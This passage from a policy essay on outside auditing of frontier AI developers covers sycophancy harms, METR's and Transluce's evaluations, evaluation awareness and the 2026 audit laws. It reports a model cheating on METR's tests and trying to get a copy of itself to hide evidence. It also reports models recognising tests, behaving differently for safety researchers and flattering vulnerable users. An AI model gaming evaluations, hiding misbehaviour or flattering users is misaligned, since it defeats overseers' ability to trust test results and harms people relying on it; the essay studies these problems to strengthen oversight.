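| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the August scores were bound to be low and are a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. But when the company released the August version, it could not have known how badly that version would do on the tests. It has since made both tests a standard part of its release process. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was also developing tests that simulate long conversations, in which it had earlier admitted that its safeguards could weaken.

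Outsiders can hardly check the promise to let testers' unease stop a launch, because a cancelled update usually leaves no public trace. There is some evidence that the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

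Sycophancy also remains common across the industry. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations designed to reveal it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of them. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%, which would have looked like a near-complete success to a developer that measured only sycophancy. But in a separate set of conversations, where a good answer needed some warmth, the same instruction raised Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. The instruction also made the other seven models less sycophantic and colder.

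### Harm to vulnerable users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. A list of cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain the crises that built up over months. The cases are better evidence about GPT-4o in general, including the version that OpenAI restored.

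The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy led to his death, and that the chatbot helped him plan it and advised him to hide an earlier attempt from them. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) expressed sympathy but said that the complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats and that the court needed to know about his mental health and circumstances. The company's court filing attributed the harm partly to "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to LexisNexis.

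Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to the Daily Journal, his estate alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his delusion that family and friends were trying to kill him. In October 2026, eight American states filed their own suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

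A California court is handling many of the private claims together. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on those cases because first filings often leave out important facts. That is fair, but the company's own figures suggest that many users are at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time would be 560,000 people. Most of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, but a chatbot that agrees with delusions could still make their illness worse.

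### How far the hospital comparison holds

At Stafford, overseers trusted the performance figures, and nurses who could see the harm had little influence. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let good trial results outweigh the unease of people who knew the product well. Its testers at least had a part in the decision, whereas Helene Donnelly's complaint about falsified waiting times never reached anyone outside the trust.

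OpenAI also found out much faster. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, many of whom could see the flattery and post examples online. The company began to undo the update within four days and published both post-mortems within about a week of the launch. At Stafford the full investigation began months after the first alert, and no one could have restored the missing nurses overnight. But software can also spread a fault quickly, and OpenAI had sent the faulty version to all its users in two days.

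The public noticed that the flattery was ridiculous. Quieter forms of sycophancy affected users in private conversations and did not provoke the same outcry. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff who investigated misuse were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

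## Outside testing of frontier AI models

OpenAI checked its April 2025 update itself, and its users found the fault. Developers also let some outsiders examine their models, often before release. By late 2026 these outsiders included government institutes in Britain and the United States and a few small research groups.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the British government's testing programme. The institute tests how well developers' safeguards hold up and whether people could lose control of a model. Some of its tests check whether a model can do simplified AI research or copy itself to other computers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

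Among the independent groups, the nonprofit METR measures how difficult a task a model can complete without help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from the people in charge of it. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave, including how they treat different users.

These groups need the developers' cooperation for much of their work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

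### Testing a model and auditing its developer

A model test checks something about the software, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An audit of the developer also covers the people and procedures around the model. An auditor might ask who can stop a launch, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what staff do with unreleased models.

Brundage and colleagues warn that someone who tests one part in isolation may mistake the result for an assessment of the whole. A model can do harm inside the company that built it, so even perfect tests of released products would miss some risks. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to audit at that level or the third.

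An outside tester with a sycophancy test could have caught the flattery in OpenAI's update. But an auditor would have had to speak to the staff or read their messages to learn that the expert testers were uneasy.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the research group Redwood, distinguishes outsiders who generate facts, such as by running a model through a set of tasks, from those who analyse evidence, such as by looking for gaps in a company's safety argument. He thinks the two jobs take different skills, and he expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter. If he is right, auditors will get most of their evidence from the company they are auditing. Relying on evidence from the organisation under inspection was also the main weakness of the system that passed Stafford.

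### Two assessments by METR

In June 2026, METR published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In November, it published a study closer to a company audit, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | METR's summary does not give it | Apparently some weeks between August and October |
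| Access | The final model, a "railfree" version, the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | A private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive internal data |
| Payment | No fee | No fee |
| Developer's power over the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| What METR could not settle | How capable the model was | What much of the evidence meant |

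METR accepts no compensation for these assessments, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. This conflict of interest is weaker than that of an American hospital accreditor, which depends on fees from the hospitals it accredits. Still, a tester that loses a developer's goodwill may not get access to the developer's next model.

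METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks that people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes about half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol ruined METR's measurement by cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same software.

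METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating as failure, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under examination. The judgment may well be right, but METR's own tests contributed little to it.

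METR had far more evidence to examine for the Anthropic study. It concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

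METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. So METR has been willing to contradict a company it depends on for access, and the company has let it do so in public.

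Other reviews have relied on much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's own account can find a bad argument more easily than a missing fact. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators much deeper access, including places inside the company.

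### What the public gets to read

OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for trade secrets, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning is justified, because an informal understanding is most likely to break down when a tester has found something that would stop a launch.

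Omissions from outside testers' published reports can be minor. After METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed what had been left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said the omissions did not affect the conclusions.

Anthropic cut much more from the November study. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to describe which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly where, whereas Monitor did not know what Dame Pauline Fielding had found at Morecambe Bay when it approved the trust.

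Buck calls this arrangement "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. The auditor sees private facts and publishes a conclusion without disclosing them. The public learns more than it otherwise would, but it can't check the auditor's reasoning and has to trust it.

An assessor also has to decide how to treat a company that refuses access. If the assessor makes its best guess about what it can't see, a company with something bad to hide will be judged more favorably for refusing. If the assessor assumes the worst, it will sometimes be unfair, and people inside the company will know. When one rating project marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, some staff at Google DeepMind thought the ratings less credible.

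### Why developers limit access

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason if one thinks AI is already advancing too fast. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive information before publication. Developers also have to worry about theft, since anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

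The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, adds practical objections in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). To repeat a company's tests exactly, an assessor may need technical systems that the company cannot securely share, or techniques that are trade secrets. Repeating every test also takes a lot of time and computing power, so assessors more often repeat only those with results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. The forum sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's own checks, which are done by people who know the model far better.

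These are good reasons for caution, but they mostly justify limits on what an assessor may publish or take away. A company can often protect its secrets and still show them to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, could read the full report, and the public a shorter one.

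Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, is nonetheless sceptical of redaction. She told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that deciding what to cut will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her worry is reasonable as long as the company alone decides what counts as secret.

### Models that recognise a test

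Even an assessor with complete access can be misled if the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better than it otherwise would, as the staff of Whorlton Hall did in front of visitors. It may also perform worse on purpose, so that testers underestimate what it can do.

Apollo Research noticed in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always identified one of its scenarios as a test of alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. Fortune (2025) reported that during a test its evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", a later version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told them it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. The problem is not limited to clumsy tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts, from simple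 chats to complex tasks, in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use.

Some models can also detect when testers have written part of the model's side of a conversation, which testers sometimes do to see how it continues. In research published by the AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9% to 35% of such passages that went against its preferences, and never wrongly flagged one of its own. Models also often returned to their usual answers without mentioning that anything was odd.

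Evaluation awareness mainly makes good results less reliable. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the testers know that it can, but a model that does nothing wrong may be safe or may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose, using the same kind of invented figures as in the hospital example, that one model in 20 has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 60% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 2.2%. If four out of five of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 12% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.6%.

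This explains an odd passage in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught all this, because a company that does so would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model with a much cleaner record, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a normal pre-release test cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

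### The Transluce study

In August 2026, Transluce reported on a related ability, which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues call user awareness. A model can often identify its user. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's email address in the text the model reads. The researchers tested whether a model behaves differently when only the user's identity changes.

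The researchers created fake accounts under 280 identities, split into four equal groups. The first group was well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers. The second had the same employers but invented names, to separate the effect of fame from that of the workplace. The third was celebrities from outside AI, and the fourth was ordinary Americans. For each identity, the model did four kinds of task, none related to who the user was. It predicted how it would act in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

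With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. Its grades were also lower, by 0.11 points out of ten. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are too small for anyone to notice in a conversation.

Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predicted behaviour fell by five points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, another well-known name on the list, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. In a further test of Askell's identity on 24 models from several companies, confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 models, and the drop was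 statistically significant in 16.

Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities in the study but took eight of the ten highest places for overall effect, and they are also the people most likely to be testing models. Many tests use made-up people and companies, and the study suggests that these tests can miss the way a model treats someone important. None of this is evidence that models hide dangerous abilities from testers. The tasks were artificial, and Zhong and colleagues say the behaviour they found is not obviously harmful.

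Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Testers read it for signs that the model has recognised the situation, and it used to give some warning. In the trials with Askell's identity, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its reasoning, and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64%. In the latest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3%, although their answers still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

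The study does not establish why the newer models stopped mentioning it. One clue is that most of Claude's drop in confidence remained when the researchers switched off its reasoning. A model can apparently adapt to the user without writing anything about them, so its reasoning was never a complete record. Training may also have discouraged such remarks, which is a reason for developers not to punish models for what they write in their reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with refraining from this. For some Claude models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. These may have left out a few mentions, but that cannot explain a decline across nearly every family of models.

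Nobody has a good solution yet. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that checking random samples of real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, because samples of real use would show whether a model's good behaviour in tests carries over, but only after the public has started using it.

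### Too few auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they do not understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team. The Frontier Model Forum also reported in 2025 that few outside groups could do rigorous and secure assessments. Auditors and developers need many of the same specialists, and developers can usually pay more.

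Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the work is also getting harder. METR has had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks to keep up with the models. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. AI therefore does not yet seem able to relieve the shortage, even though it already writes a great deal of software.

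### Access to people

Chiodo, whose main complaint is about what auditors get to see, told Krywko that they mostly need access to people. He said an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because neither can get anything done.

He exaggerates a little. METR has found real gaps in Anthropic's arguments largely by reading them. But documents are much better for testing an argument than for finding what it omits. At Stafford, assessors had concluded from paperwork alone that the wards were clean. An employee can tell an auditor which of the million documents matters, or that the important conversation was never written down.

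Some assessors have been able to interview a developer's staff. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it interviewed key employees, read internal material and received written answers to its questions. Interviews work less well if the company chooses who attends, or if staff fear for their jobs.

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, is an example of what an employee may know. He led the writing of the company's safety reports, which outsiders read to learn how it tested a new model. He worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was "broken", a word quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the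 Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take enough care. He argued that OpenAI is bound to have failures because it fixes problems as they appear, and that these failures grow as its models become more capable. He cited a recent case in which OpenAI failed to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

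OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had some evidence to support its reply. That same week it shelved the launch of a new model, Astra, because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

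Someone who reads the 12 safety reports on which Robinson was lead author learns what OpenAI tested and found, but probably not whether he thought the company had taken enough care. An auditor could have asked him. Since his view is one person's judgment, and people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, the auditor could then have asked others who worked on those launches the same question.

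## Audit laws and pledges for AI developers in 2026

METR could examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because the companies let it, on terms agreed in private. In 2026 lawmakers began to make such access a legal duty. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits, California passed two laws regulating auditors, and members of Congress proposed a stricter federal scheme. Six companies also promised the White House that they would hire auditors before the end of the year.

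### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks.

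The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The Act bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the free use of models that METR accepts would count. It also sets no limit on how long a company can keep the same auditor, and the hope of being rehired can sway an auditor much as a bonus would. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years would forgo $8 million if a harsh first report lost the client, even though no single payment depended on a result. American hospital accreditors and the Gujarat auditors had the same conflict of interest.

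The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements for its framework and public reports. The company must follow its own framework, publish a report on each new model, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check those statements, an auditor would have to test some of the company's claims about its models. But the company writes its own framework, and the Act lists the subjects the framework must cover but does not set how safe a model has to be. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore comply in full. Stafford's assessors had a similar problem, because many of the standards they applied required only that the hospital have a system for a given purpose.

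The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, would have fallen outside this definition because any harm it did was to individual users in separate conversations.

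Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The Act does not expressly entitle auditors to interview staff, yet they must assess whether the senior people responsible for safety have enough power, which is hard to judge from documents alone.

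The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company decides what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The Act gives them no express right to the full report, so they may struggle to tell whether a redaction was justified.

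If a company hires no auditor or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The Act does not bar a company from releasing a model after a bad audit. Publishing the findings may therefore put more pressure on developers than the fines, as it did on the hospitals in Wisconsin.

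### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two audit laws on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a special status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result.

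The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an auditor, but it gives them a mild reason to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI model, a court may treat an audit done to the new standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The other law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029. It covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess systems they helped design. They also may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any important evidence they could not get, which is useful because the law gives them no right of access. The report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it.

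An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company can wait until the report is signed.

California will register auditors, but it will not require frontier developers to use them. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Illinois requires audits but does not register or license auditors.

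### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a federal bill with two layers of outside checks. A bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

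The lower layer is a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The upper layer would apply only to those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. Each developer in the upper layer would have to retain a private verifier licensed by the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department.

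| | Illinois | California | Federal bill, yearly audit | Federal bill, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The company, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The company; the fee cannot depend on the result | The company; designated verifiers' fees cannot depend on the result | The company; the fee cannot depend on the result | The company retains the verifier; the Under Secretary writes the conflict-of-interest rules |
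| What is audited | Compliance with the Act and with the company's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| Guaranteed access | Materials | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who sees the report | Public and officials, with redactions | The company | Public, with redactions; the Under Secretary gets an uncut copy | Public, with redactions; the Under Secretary gets the report when the company does |
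| What follows a failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No penalty for the company; the auditor can lose its registration | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The same fines, and possibly an emergency order restricting the model |

The bill improves on the Illinois law in several ways. Auditors could interview staff. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising little. The fine would grow by $1 million a day and reach $365 million in a year, enough to matter even to a company with revenue of $50 billion.

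The licensed verifier would report at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier learned something that overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report this within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily suspend the model or restrict its use. The deadlines are a sensible addition, because hospital overseers often asked for an action plan and then failed to check that anyone carried it out.

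The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. This would allow something like Medicare's old validation surveys, in which a second team independently inspected the same hospital. However, the bill does not require a different verifier to do the repeat assessment, and it sets no minimum number of repeats, so officials could leave the power unused.

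The standard that verifiers would apply is much harder to defend. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small and very uncertain chance of a deadly pandemic. Two competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence, so a conflicting second opinion would not show that the first was careless. The bill would also allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one.

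Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small organisations could risk taking the work. But with this immunity, the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

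The bill would override state laws on auditing frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists the Illinois law among those to be overridden, so Illinois might never hold its first audit. This would be a good exchange if Congress kept the federal rules intact. If Congress weakened the audit requirements but kept the override, the country could have less auditing than the states had planned.

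OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported a federal requirement of this kind.

### Voluntary commitments

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review its compliance.

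The accord is the quickest of the American schemes, since Illinois will not require an auditor for another year. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. The dated commitments also do not specify what the auditor may see, who pays, or who reads the findings. Much will depend on the contracts, which the companies might not publish.

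The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is reasonable because there are few evaluators, but it means that the shortage can excuse a company from outside evaluation. The commitment covers tests of models, not an audit of the company.

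### Incident reports and staff who speak up

The state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents between audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws follow a single template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report an incident and protects certain employees who raise concerns. The Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, give developers 72 hours.

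The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Illinois requires developers to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it results in death or injury. The federal bill would require them to report both even if no one was hurt. This is clearly better, because a stolen model can do damage months later, and a near miss reveals a danger without anyone being hurt.

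Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must tell those staff each month what it has done in response, and must share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except those whom a report accuses. These rules might have helped Helene Donnelly, whose complaint about falsified waiting times at Stafford led to no formal decision.

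But the Act protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Someone who shared David Robinson's worry that OpenAI was moving too fast might not be protected. The outside auditor is also not on the Act's list of people to whom an employee can safely disclose a danger. Other Illinois law may protect an engineer who talks to the auditor, but the engineer would still have reason to hesitate.

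*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving officials the means to check. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Levels of assurance

The Illinois law and the federal bill both require auditors to follow generally accepted practices, but AI safety has few such practices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem. Evaluators often cannot be sure a test measures what they intended, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

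Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that auditors can use to state how much checking supports their conclusions. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. A level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. If two auditors both reported finding no serious problem, one after a month of reading and the other after years of monitoring, readers could use the levels to judge how much more to trust the second report.

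The proposal calls for auditors to check a company's specific claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards, because a company can describe a bad practice accurately. Auditors should examine the organisation as well as its models. They need deep access to confidential information, with enough security that the company can safely grant it. According to the proposal, even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

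By these measures, an Illinois audit looks closest to the bottom of the scale, because it happens once a year and depends on the company to hand over the right materials. The federal verifier would work continuously, which is an important part of the top level, but the company would provide information "upon request". A verifier cannot request a document it doesn't know exists. At Stafford, for example, no regulator knew about the review of surgery.

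People could also misread the levels. Hospital ratings show how readily people reduce a complicated judgment to a grade, and a company that earned "level two" might advertise it as a mark of safety. Auditors would have to publish their findings with the level, so that readers did not mistake a thorough audit of a dangerous company for a favorable one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

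An evaluator who worked in the company's offices every day could learn things that no document request would uncover, such as the testers' unease at OpenAI in April 2025. She would also see how the company normally operates, because its staff can prepare for a yearly visit, as a hospital's do, but would find it hard to keep up a performance every day.

The main objection is that the evaluator would gradually become a colleague. She would rely on the company's engineers to explain their work, eat lunch with them, and perhaps hope to join them. Even if she is honest, she may stop recording a certain kind of failure after a year of hearing that it is normal. AI policy is also a small field. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Such moves do not discredit their work, but an evaluator who expects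 to make one has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would help, but they would leave just as they had begun to understand the company. A ban on working for the company afterwards would deter some of the best candidates, since few other employers can use their skills. Paying evaluators from outside the company would remove one source of pressure, but it would not stop them from liking the people they work with. It would be safer to have someone who has never met the staff review the evaluator's notes, though that reviewer will miss anything the evaluator has stopped noticing.

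Confidentiality is also harder for an embedded evaluator than for a visitor, because she sees many more secrets and the company will want a say in what she publishes. In the November study of Anthropic's research, METR could describe where the company had cut evidence but could not restore it. Under the federal bill, officials would see the licensed verifier's full report and could ask the Under Secretary to review any cut they thought excessive. That arrangement would protect an embedded evaluator's findings better than leaving the final decision to the company.

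I think the objection is a good reason not to rely on embedded evaluators alone, but a weaker reason to exclude them, because an evaluator who has grown too friendly may still report things an outsider would never have learned.

### Public or private auditors

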